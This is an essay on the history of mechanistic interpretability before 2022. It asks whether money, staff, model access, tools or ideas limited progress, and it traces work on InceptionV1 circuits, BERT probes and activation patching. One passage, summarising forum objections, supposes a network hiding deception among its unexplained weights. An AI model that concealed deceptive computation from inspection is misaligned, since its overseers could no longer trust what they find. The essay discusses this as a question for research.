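# Could more money, staff or model access have sped up transformer interpretability before 2022?

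## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a trained neural network into algorithms that a person can follow. Engineers choose a network's design and training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and the engineers usually cannot explain what those numbers do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. A small group around Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, managed this for parts of an image classifier from 2018 onwards. In December 2021, a team Olah led at a newer company, Anthropic, published the first comparable account of language models, which covered only very small ones.

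Would more money, staff or better access to models before 2022 have produced that second result, and the work that built on it, usefully sooner? Or did progress depend on ideas and tools that no budget at the time would have bought?

A funder who expects very capable AI systems by some date, and wants people to be able to inspect them by then, can speed up the research only by adding whatever is scarce. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview, Olah estimated that safety researchers who depend on other people's models work one to three years behind the newest ones. He argued that doing safety research inside an effort to train large models would "shave off a couple of years". This claim about what was scarce needs checking against the record, because Olah had just helped to start a company on the strength of it. How much a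 saved year matters also depends on what the research can do. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper who went on to run Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, summarised Nanda's change of view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. In the simplest kind, each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small sum. It takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total. In the vision model that Olah's group studied, the function replaces a negative total with zero:

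activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every new picture or sentence. Someone who has the weights can compute every activation, but someone who can only send text to a model and read the reply sees neither the weights nor the activations. This is why access to models is a candidate explanation.

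A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which is a weighted mix of neurons. A single neuron is often enough to represent a feature, but one neuron in the same vision model responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron that detects cars because its weights make it respond to windows in the upper part of its patch of the image and wheels in the lower part. In the interview, Olah compared neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its instructions, which make sense only to a reader who knows what the variables hold.

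That model, InceptionV1, is a convolutional network. It applies each small grid of weights, five by five for instance, at every position in the image, so one line detector covers the whole image. Olah estimated that such a network has perhaps ten thousand times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological network, few enough for people to look at every one. Because of the grid, each neuron also receives information from fixed relative positions, such as one step left or two steps up.

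Fixed positions suit images better than text, because the relevant word in a text may be three words back or three hundred. A transformer, the design behind modern language models, handles this with attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another and select the source position based on what is written there.

### One sentence through a transformer

When a language model reaches the second "Barack" in the sentence "Barack Obama sat and Barack Obama smiled", it has to predict the next word. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models in the 2021 paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token, so the second "Barack" is token five.

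The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a running sum. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, and what one layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at position five into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

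Even a model with no layers between its input and output could predict "Obama" after "Barack". It can learn from its training text which token tends to follow which, and "Obama" often follows "Barack".

The model can also predict "Obama" through attention, using two layers. In the first layer, a head copies some information about the previous token into each position, so the residual stream at position two carries information about both "Obama" and the "Barack" before it. In the second layer, a different head at position five compares the current token with the copied information, finds the match at position two and copies "Obama" across, which raises the score for "Obama". A head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it is called an induction head.

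A standard transformer also has a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, a plain network of neurons, after each attention layer. An MLP layer processes each position separately. At position five, it can use information that attention heads have moved there, but it cannot fetch anything from position two. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they are the part that Elhage and colleagues mostly could not interpret. Early in the network, they found neurons that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings, but they had much more trouble with the rest. They left MLP layers out of the small models in their paper.

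Both routes produce "Obama", so the output alone does not show which one the model used. To test their account, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a string of random tokens, repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow others does not help with such a string, yet the induction heads still attended to the right places.

### Three aims under one name

Researchers use the word "interpretability" for several different aims, and the Obama sentence helps to separate them.

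Some researchers want to explain a single prediction. Their methods, including saliency maps for images and general-purpose techniques such as LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. These scores can mislead, because many of the methods measure how the output responds to a slight change in the input. When an induction head attends very strongly to one position, a slight change barely affects its attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that the token that made the match possible, the first "Barack" in the sentence, may then receive little credit.

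A second group tests what information a layer holds. The usual method is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recover some property of the text, such as whether a noun is plural. A probe on position two, after the first layer, would probably recover that the previous token was "Barack", but it would not show that any later part of the network uses that fact. Much of the academic work on BERT, a transformer from Google, used probes, and there was enough of it to get its own name, "BERTology".

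The third aim is to recover the algorithm, meaning what each head reads, where it writes that information, and how these steps produce the prediction. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for this in vision models, which is that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. They also rebuilt a curve detector by setting its weights by hand, and the copy behaved much like the original.

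The question about money, staff and access concerns this third aim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes three threads, but its first is building models designed to be interpretable, and it counts probes as mechanistic work. By that definition, people were doing mechanistic interpretability on transformers well before 2021, so there is much less delay to explain. The narrower definition, which excludes probes, is better for this purpose because a probe on "Barack" would not help distinguish the two routes to "Obama". But any estimate of the delay depends in good part on which definition is used.

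### Five possible bottlenecks

The bottleneck for a result is the input that would have brought the result forward most if it alone had been increased. The candidates are money, staff, model access, tools and ideas.

Money means funds for salaries and computing. The best evidence that a lack of money slowed progress would be a researcher with a definite project who could not pay for it, followed by results once somebody did. Results that ran on hardware any university department owns would be evidence against a shortage of money for computing. Money is hard to separate from the other candidates because it also hires people and buys software. A shortage of money in the strict sense therefore requires that there were people available to hire.

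Staff means people able and willing to do this work, and a backlog of tractable problems would suggest a shortage of them. Olah described such a backlog in 2021, saying the field had "so much low-hanging fruit" and few people working on it. But he was recruiting at the time, and problems that look easy to the person with the most practice may not be easy for a newcomer. The field's later growth offers a better test than his impression. 80,000 Hours, introducing a later interview with Nanda, said the field had grown from "a handful of people" to potentially hundreds in five years. If staff was the constraint, results should have multiplied along with the people.

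Access means being able to read the weights and activations of a suitable model. It was the bottleneck if results followed quickly whenever a model became public, or if people inside the large companies kept finding things that outsiders could not, but not if cheap public models sat unused for years. The testimony is mixed. According to the author contributions statement in the 2021 paper, access to models, "including large models", made all of the team's interpretability research possible. It adds that the models used as examples are small, but that experiments on large models informed the framework. This establishes that the team used large models, but not that it needed them.

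Tools are software for accessing and displaying a model's internals. Elhage and colleagues call one in-house library, Garcon, crucial to their analysis; it gives researchers easy access to the activations and parameters of a model of any size. Tools were the bottleneck only if people asked the right question earlier and gave up because they had no way to see the answer. If one engineer could have written the missing tool in a few weeks, that suggests a different bottleneck, perhaps a lack of engineers or interest.

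Ideas are the hardest of the five to pin down. Ideas here means knowing what to look for and how to rewrite a model's mathematics to make it visible. The typical sign of a shortage of ideas is years in which everything else was in place and nothing happened, followed by a paper that outsiders could reproduce with few resources. Olah's description of the field fits such a shortage. He called it pre-paradigmatic, historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for a field whose members do not yet agree on its questions or on what would count as an answer. He also listed approaches of his own that had failed, including one based on topology and another that compressed a network's activations into fewer dimensions.

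We would expect a public model to go unused if nobody had the idea, but also if hardly anybody was looking. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematical observations were not new and that other papers had already stated or implied many of them. Perhaps the hardest part of the question is telling whether the field lacked an idea or a person with a reason to put these observations together, and dates alone will not settle it.

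### Counterfactuals and lag

We can't rerun 2019 with twice the budget, so the evidence is limited to dates, models, author lists and the recollections of the people involved. This evidence is fairly good for ruling out causes of delay. If anyone could download a model in a given year, for example, lack of access to it can't have held up a study of it two years later. The evidence is much less useful for showing that more money, staff or access would have worked. A grant for "interpretability" in 2019 might well have paid for more saliency maps and probes, since the right approach was far less obvious then than it is now. Individual decisions also matter a lot because so few people were involved. Olah said in the 2021 interview that he had moved to language models only very recently. If he had moved in 2019, that might have mattered more than any grant, or it might have prevented the vision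 work that the later approach drew on.

The lag of a result, meaning the time between when it first became feasible and when somebody produced it, is easier to estimate. A result counts as feasible once a competent researcher, told what to look for, could have produced it with the models, hardware and general-purpose software of the day. If feasibility also required every necessary idea to exist already, lags would shrink to almost nothing by definition. Lag measures the delay that the material inputs do not explain. It is also the most time that extra staff or better ideas could have saved on a result, since neither could have produced it before it was feasible.

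Olah and colleagues write that microscopes seem to have languished as a scientific tool for around fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. Cells could have been discovered that much earlier only if the earliest microscopes were powerful enough to show them. If they were too weak, the lag between feasibility and discovery was shorter. Any estimate of when a discovery became feasible is open to the same sort of correction.

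The date at the other end can slip as well, because publication comes after the work. Olah presented the ideas of *Zoom In* in a keynote talk in 2019, before the article appeared. Likewise, by the time of the 2021 interview his new team had already reverse engineered a couple of simple circuits in language models. The main public dates are these:

- 2017: Vaswani and colleagues publish the transformer design.
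- 2017: Olah and colleagues publish *Feature Visualization*.
- 2018: Olah begins trying to explain neurons in a vision model from their weights.
- March 2020: *Zoom In* appears.
- 2020: OpenAI publishes its paper on GPT-3.
- December 2020: Olah leaves OpenAI.
- March 2021: *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* appears.
- December 2021: Anthropic publishes *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

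## Reverse engineering a vision model, 2018 to 2021

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain the neurons of InceptionV1 from their weights. The network dates from 2014 and sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection that includes about a hundred kinds of dog. Distill, the online journal that published the work as a series called the Circuits thread, gave the network's size as around 10,000 distinct neurons. Other researchers could study exactly the same network, so a lack of model access can't have determined when this work began.

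A small group at OpenAI called the Clarity team did most of this work. Besides Olah, its members in 2020 were Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Ludwig Schubert and Michael Petrov.

### From pictures to weights

Researchers had long looked at the first-layer weights of vision networks, but almost never at those in later layers. Olah explained in the 80,000 Hours interview that first-layer weights multiply the red, green and blue values of pixels, so anyone can see what they do. Weights in later layers connect neurons to other neurons, so the team had to understand the neurons first.

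The obvious first step in studying a neuron is to run a large number of photographs through the network and collect the ones that activate it most, which are called dataset examples. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk at a 2020 computer vision conference, uses neuron 4b:409, which photographs of dogs activate most strongly. But photographs of dog heads also contain snouts and a particular texture of fur, and the neuron might respond to either of those alone.

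Feature visualization separates these possibilities. It starts from a noisy image x and changes the pixels, in many small steps, in whatever direction raises the neuron's activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, which isn't true of a photograph. For neuron 4b:409, the procedure produced a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as on a head, so "dog head detector" was a better description than "snout detector". The team used these images as labels for neurons because a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than a number.

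Once the neurons were labelled, researchers could interpret the weights between them. Olah and colleagues traced the dog head detectors back through four layers and found two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Negative weights connect each pathway to the other, so evidence for a left-facing head counts against a right-facing one, and vice versa. At the end, a neuron receives positive weights from both pathways and fires for a head facing either way. The team had expected a cruder detector that fires for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

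The team also tested this account by editing the network. Olah reported in the talk that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right.

### The curve detectors

The team's most thorough study was of a family of ten neurons in a layer called 3b, each of which responds to curves at a different orientation. They chose curves partly because curve detectors fell between edge detectors, which nearly everyone in the field accepted that networks contain, and detectors for heads or cars, which many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons are close enough to the input for a person to follow every path back to the pixels.

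In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first checked that the neurons respond to curves. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons, 3b:379, had responded to each. His labels matched strong activations well but matched weak ones, which are far more common, less consistently. When the team weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total.

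The team attributed most of the remainder to noise and labelling errors. Many of the "unrelated" images turned out to contain faint curves, which Cammarata had trouble judging because he was seeing afterimages by then. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the network to correct the human labels that were meant to test it. Computer-drawn shapes gave cleaner evidence. Simple curves of the right orientation raised activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and sharp angles had a weaker effect that grew as the team rounded them off.

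The next step was to explain how the network builds such a detector. The layer before 3b contains earlier, less selective curve detectors, which come from lines and very small curves in the layers before that. Leaving out other inputs, the activation of a late detector with orientation θ at position p in the image is:

late_θ(p) = max(0, Σ_φ Σ_d W_φ→θ(d) · early_φ(p + d) + b)

The sum runs over the early detectors, each with its own orientation φ, and over the 25 offsets d in a five-by-five grid around p. Each early detector therefore has a grid of 25 weights to each late detector, which can be drawn as a small picture. When the two orientations match, the positive weights trace the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. A long curve should have a short curve running along it at each point, and the late detector adds up the evidence for these short curves. When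 the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative.

This description is simplified. The grids combine two successive sets of weights but leave out the step between them that sets negative values to zero. The team also did not explain the many small weights from other neurons.

Ten late detectors and, say, ten early ones would still make 100 grids to read. Fortunately, most of them are rotated copies of each other. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this with the standard definition of equivariance:

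f(g · x) = g · f(x)

If ten curve detectors are evenly spaced, turning the image by 36 degrees moves every activation one place along the list. The weights have a matching symmetry, W_a→b = W_T(a)→T(b), where T turns both neurons by the same amount. Apart from being rotated itself, the grid of weights between two detectors therefore depends only on the angle between them, so 100 grids reduce to ten. Olah put the reduction across the whole curve circuit at a factor of 50.

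The symmetry is only approximate, and one member of a family may have slightly different connections from the rest. Finding the family in the first place can also take a lot of work. To check that the pattern was real, the team trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very badly, but as they had predicted, it learned its own versions of InceptionV1's curve, fur and boundary detectors.

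The hardest test of the team's account was to build a copy of the curve detectors with weights set by hand. Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in an empty network according to that account, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade detectors with the originals on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations, and found that they responded in much the same way. This is strong evidence that the algorithm works and that the team understood it. It is weaker evidence that the original neurons do nothing else, because drawn curves are unlikely to reveal any effects of the small weights that the team had not explained.

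Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Olah had noticed the family in mid-2018, and *Curve Circuits* came out in January 2021. The team worked on other things in between, and they say they understood the basics at first glance. But going from noticing the circuit to publishing a full account of it took about two and a half years, with an old model, good tools and no competition.

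### Three claims and the objections to them

*Zoom In*, the essay that opened the series in March 2020, used cases like this one to support three general claims. Features are the basic units of neural networks and people can understand them. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. And similar features and circuits form in different networks.

The best evidence for the first claim may be the high-low frequency detectors, early neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. They puzzled the team until they realised that the pattern often marks the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The team had not expected to find such neurons, which helps answer the common worry that people doing this type of research find only what they expect.

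Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are the main evidence on the other side. *Feature Visualization* had already shown the neuron for cats and cars in 2017. The neuron's visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no apparent common property. Such neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five features stands for 25 possible connections between features.

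One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. The model has a neuron that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. Olah also said in a talk that networks trained to play Atari games mostly seemed not to learn meaningful features.

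The essay calls its own evidence for the third claim anecdotal. The team had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks of different designs, and a few low-level features in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. The networks differed more in later layers. The claim matters a great deal for how much work the research takes. If circuits recur, researchers can build on their work on an old vision model instead of starting again with each new one.

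On the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, a post about the essay by Olah and colleagues drew several objections. One commenter brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow simple rules. Anyone can predict one cell one step ahead, but this doesn't help much to predict the whole grid a million steps later. Another replied that a trained network differs because it has learned from the real world, which has a lot of regular structure.

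A second worry was that researchers would explain 95 percent of the weights while something dangerous, such as deception, was in the other 5 percent. One answer was to rebuild the network using only the explained part and measure how much performance it lost. Another was that something so important would probably not stay hidden unless the network was actively hiding it. A third commenter doubted this, since a network could easily carry out an important computation in a form that is merely hard to understand. The work on InceptionV1 couldn't settle the dispute, because nobody had explained anything close to 95 percent of the network.

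The objection that matters most for language models concerned residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are absent from InceptionV1. A commenter thought the success of very deep networks with residual connections counted against the essay, since such networks seem to "massage" the data gradually instead of assembling parts into wholes. Every standard transformer has these connections, so if he was right, the method would work less well on the models people most wanted to use it on.

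The evidence since then mostly goes against him, at least for features. One of the four networks with curve detectors was a ResNet, the best-known design with residual connections. So was the image half of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) reported neurons in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. Olah described one that fires for the colour yellow, the written word "yellow" and the word "banana". He said he would never have guessed that about 5 percent of the last layer had to do with geography.

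These findings also led to predictions about behaviour. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers used it to make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* notes that they did this work on the second-smallest ResNet version of CLIP that OpenAI was releasing.

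Nobody, however, rebuilt a CLIP circuit by hand as the team had done for curves. In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) found many neurons in the middle of a small ResNet that respond to the same thing at different sizes, and observed that networks with designs other than InceptionV1's were still largely unexplored. Networks with residual connections can clearly have readable features, but few people had tested how well the circuits in such vision models can be read.

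### Thirty percent of one network

In his 2020 talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80 percent coverage of the early layers. The depth of that understanding varied widely. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) sorts the first 1,056 neurons into families, but says that many had received only a few minutes' attention.

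*Interpretability* (Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead, October 2021) includes a research prompt that Olah wrote for a call for proposals. The prompt puts the share of InceptionV1 that had been explained at about 30 percent, the same figure as more than a year before. Coverage had probably stopped growing, because the team had turned to writing up its results and studying CLIP, and Olah had left OpenAI in December 2020. He may instead have been repeating an old estimate.

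The largest circuit anyone had carefully explained was the curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. Olah called this gap the main weakness of the approach, and in the 80,000 Hours interview he gave several reasons to think it could be closed.

He expected features to become clearer as models improve, because weak models mix things together when they lack the capacity to form the right abstractions. His evidence was a paper led by Jacob Hilton, in which more varied training data made a model's features easier to interpret. Recurring patterns, which he called motifs, could also help. Rotational symmetry had saved a factor of 50, and other motifs might save as much elsewhere. But closing a gap of several millionfold would take about four such savings multiplied together, in addition to the one that had helped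 the team reach 50,000 parameters.

Olah put more hope in larger-scale structure. Groups of neurons sometimes do related work, a bit like tissues in a body, so an auditor worried about manipulation might need to examine only the part of a model that handles social reasoning. This was largely speculative in 2021. The Circuits thread had found that similar neurons gather in the same branch when a layer is divided into branches, but nobody had found a region for social reasoning, and Olah labeled the example in his prompt as fictional.

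Finally, Olah thought it was not "entirely crazy" to have 1,000 people systematically audit a model if the stakes were high enough. He preferred this to having AI systems do the auditing, partly because he wanted people to understand the models and partly because the proposals for automating it seemed immature to him.

A rough calculation suggests that a large company could have paid people to examine every neuron in GPT-3's MLP layers. *Zoom In* mentions "thousands of hours" spent on individual neurons, which for 3,000 neurons comes to an hour or two each. At that rate, a thousand full-time auditors would get through about a million neurons a year, so GPT-3's 4.7 million would take several years. The plan's weakness is its assumption that an hour or two is enough to understand a neuron, which is not true of a neuron with five meanings.

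### What more people would have bought

*Zoom In* has six authors. The citation for the whole Circuits thread lists nine people for nine articles, and at least six of those people worked at OpenAI for some or all of the period. The thread also had an open Slack channel, small projects for anyone who asked, and notebooks that reproduced many of its results. In 2020, Olah counted more than 300 members in the channel, about 20 active participants, and about ten researchers from several institutions working on circuits projects. By January 2021 the channel had more than 600 members.

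The number of interested people doubled, but the number of named authors stayed in single figures. Some of the outside work got as far as unpublished drafts, but very little of it appeared in the thread. There was a shortage of people who could turn an interest into finished research, and probably also of experienced researchers with time to teach others how. *Zoom In* credits Olah with giving advice and mentorship throughout, but his time was limited. There were practical obstacles too. A reader who commented on Bergal and Beckstead's post had spent longer than he expected finding the notebooks.

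If the field was short of paid, supervised time, money could have bought some of it. In his prompt, Olah recommends studying new features and circuits as a first project because it carries little risk, and says that a newcomer can "reliably find new interesting features". At an hour or two per neuron, the 7,000 unexplained neurons in InceptionV1 would take one person perhaps four to eight years. Half a dozen trained newcomers might have made a first pass in about a year. That would have had some value even if it taught nobody anything about language, because Olah thought that demonstrating one fully understood network might make society much more willing to invest in the field. Many researchers still doubted that the exercise made sense, and a colleague Olah respected had once told him that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

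But the first pass had begun with the easy layers, close to the input, and polysemantic neurons would have slowed those extra people down in the rest. They would also have missed features in the layers that the team thought it knew best. The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the orientations they cover, which *Curve Detectors* had attributed partly to other neurons that respond to two orientations at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, a later tool that can find features spread across several neurons, to the same early layers. It found more curve detectors that fill gaps in the family, and it also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts.

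Those features were already in the network, but no number of people inspecting one neuron at a time could have found them, because no single neuron corresponded to any of them. More staff would therefore have sped up work on the early layers of InceptionV1 only to a point, which the team had nearly reached by 2020. Further progress required a different method.

### What carried over to language

Working from known inputs and outputs carried over well to transformers. A transformer takes in tokens and predicts tokens, and a very small one does little computation in between. Researchers could also apply the same standard of proof, which was to predict what a change to the weights would do.

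Feature visualization, the main tool, did not carry over to text because it changes pixels in small steps, and a token such as "cat" can't be changed slightly. Rotational symmetry has no obvious counterpart in text, and in his 2021 prompt Olah still listed whether language models contain anything similar as an open question. The arithmetic of attention is also different. In InceptionV1, a positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector always means that wheels count towards cars. How strongly an attention head attends from one position to another depends on a product of two vectors, one from each position, so no single weight can be read that way.

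Language models also had polysemantic neurons, but looking at single neurons still had some use there. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) found that when a transformer trained only on text received pictures as input, some of its neurons became active for particular image content. Changing these neurons could remove a concept from the model's caption.

The field's most practised group spent at most about two years on vision that it could have spent on transformers. Olah was working on curves in mid-2018, before researchers outside the big companies had much of a language model to study, and he switched to transformers around the end of 2020. The vision work gave the field some confidence that the weights of a trained network contain readable algorithms, which was very much in dispute. Vision was a good place to test this, because anybody can look at a picture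 and see whether it shows a curve. Olah had already abandoned at least two other approaches to interpretability. Had he started with transformers and failed to read their MLP neurons, he could easily have concluded that they contained nothing readable.

The delay was avoidable in principle. Two or three people could have started on small language models in 2019 while the rest continued with InceptionV1. But they would have needed to believe in the approach before most of the evidence for it was public, and nearly everyone who did was already on the Clarity team.

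## Academic research on BERT and GPT-2, 2018 to 2021

While the Clarity team worked on InceptionV1, many more academics were studying transformers. Google released BERT in 2018 and OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, and anyone could download the weights of both. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) covered over 150 studies of BERT alone. If having many researchers and open weights were enough to recover algorithms from a transformer, some of these academics should have done so.

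The figure of 150 overstates how many people were looking inside the model, because much of the survey is about training BERT better, adapting it to particular tasks or making it smaller. Still, this was an established field. The BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of research on language model internals. In 2020 the ACL gave the subject a track at its main conference. Most of the researchers came from natural language processing (NLP), and many of their questions came from linguistics, such as whether BERT represents the grammatical structure of a sentence.

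BERT fills in hidden words in a text and can use the words on both sides of each gap. GPT-2 predicts the next token from only the tokens before it.

### What a successful probe shows

To probe for a property such as a word's part of speech, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, records the vector h for each word at one layer, and trains a classifier on those vectors. A simple probe has the form:

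p(property | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, not the language model. If the classifier labels the words of new sentences correctly, the property must be recoverable from h.

Researchers repeated this layer by layer to get a rough map of the model. Most maps of BERT put grammar in the middle layers. Hewitt and Manning, for instance, could best reconstruct the depth of words in a sentence's grammatical tree from layers six to nine of the twelve-layer version. But Rogers and colleagues also report conflicting results. One group found basic grammatical information in the early layers with probes, while another, using different tests, read parts of speech best from the middle layers.

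A probe's good score may reflect what the classifier has learned rather than what the model has learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that, without proper experimental design, many probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. Better baselines can fix this problem.

Information that the model holds but never uses is harder to deal with. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a simple network in which a probe succeeds on information that has no effect on the output. Researchers already knew of the problem in 2019, when Tenney and colleagues wrote about their own probes that "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used". Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and checking whether the predictions changed. They found that language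 modelling does rely on part-of-speech information, but this does not show what the model does with it.

Probes are still widely used. The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that such methods can sometimes substitute for mechanistic analysis, presumably when it is enough to know that the information is present in the model.

### What attention heads do

For each word, an attention head computes weights that sum to one and determine how much information it takes from every other word. Researchers can draw these weights as lines between words, which made heads popular to study.

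In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) compared BERT's attention weights with grammatical relations. They found heads that attend to the direct objects of verbs, the determiners of nouns and the objects of prepositions with high accuracy. Another head links mentions of the same person or thing, and Rogers and colleagues report that it does this about as well as a system of handwritten rules. No single head captured the whole grammatical tree. Many heads attended mostly to punctuation or to the markers that separate sentences. Clark and colleagues suspected that this was how a head did nothing when its pattern did not apply.

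Attention maps alone don't show whether a head matters to the output. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested this in a translation model by adding a gate to each head and penalising each open gate. Training then closed the gates on the heads whose removal hurt translation least. On English to Russian, they removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard 100-point score for translation quality. The specialised heads, whose roles people could often describe in linguistic terms, were the last to be removed.

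These studies also found one of the two steps that make up an induction head's behavior. By 2019, at least two groups had catalogued heads that attend to the previous token, which is the first step in the "Barack Obama" example. Nobody seems to have asked what a later head might do with the information that such a head copies. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) shows why a previous-token head might have seemed uninteresting. It tested how well BERT's attention captured a chosen set of linguistic features. Fewer than half of the heads had patterns varied enough to be candidates, and the paper describes the repetition among heads as a sign that BERT had more parameters than it needed. BERT may also have been the wrong model in which to look for induction heads, since it fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it.

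### Whether attention counts as explanation

A good deal of effort went into a narrower dispute over whether attention weights show which words were important to a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with saliency scores based on slight changes to the input. They also found very different attention weights that gave the same predictions, so it was hard to call any one set the reason for the output.

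Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on how one defines explanation. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a check on how much attention varies when the same model is retrained from a different random seed. They could find alternative weights that left the predictions intact, but these weights did not perform well when frozen and used in a simpler model as a diagnostic. The learned weights therefore seemed to carry information that the alternatives lacked.

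*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposed dropping the debate over attention as an explanation, because saliency methods already score the importance of each input word. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concluded only that researchers should be extremely careful with attention patterns, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

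Jain and Wallace's result is a good reason not to read attention maps as explanations, although such saliency scores are themselves unreliable where attention to one position is very strong. But settling the debate would not have brought researchers much closer to finding the algorithm a transformer uses. Both sides mainly discussed recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and asked which words mattered to a single prediction. In a transformer, attention weights show where a head reads from, but other weights determine what it copies and what later layers do with the copy. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues partly addressed this by also measuring the size of the vectors a head copies. By this measure, separator markers mattered less in BERT than attention weights alone had suggested.

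### Causal mediation and the origin of activation patching

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics, to GPT-2. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their illness. Mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect on the illness from its effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated a change to a sentence as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

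One of their prompts was "The nurse said that". They measured gender bias as the ratio of two probabilities for the next word:

y = p(he) / p(she)

In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y rose to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93.

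To find out how much of this passes through a component z, they ran the model on the nurse sentence but gave z the value it had taken on the man sentence. The indirect effect, which they averaged over many sentences, is:

indirect effect of z = y(nurse, with z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

To measure the direct effect, they did the reverse, changing the sentence while holding z at its old value. Researchers now measure the indirect effect with activation patching, the standard causal test in later work on circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit its first use in neural networks to this paper and another 2020 paper by Geiger's group.

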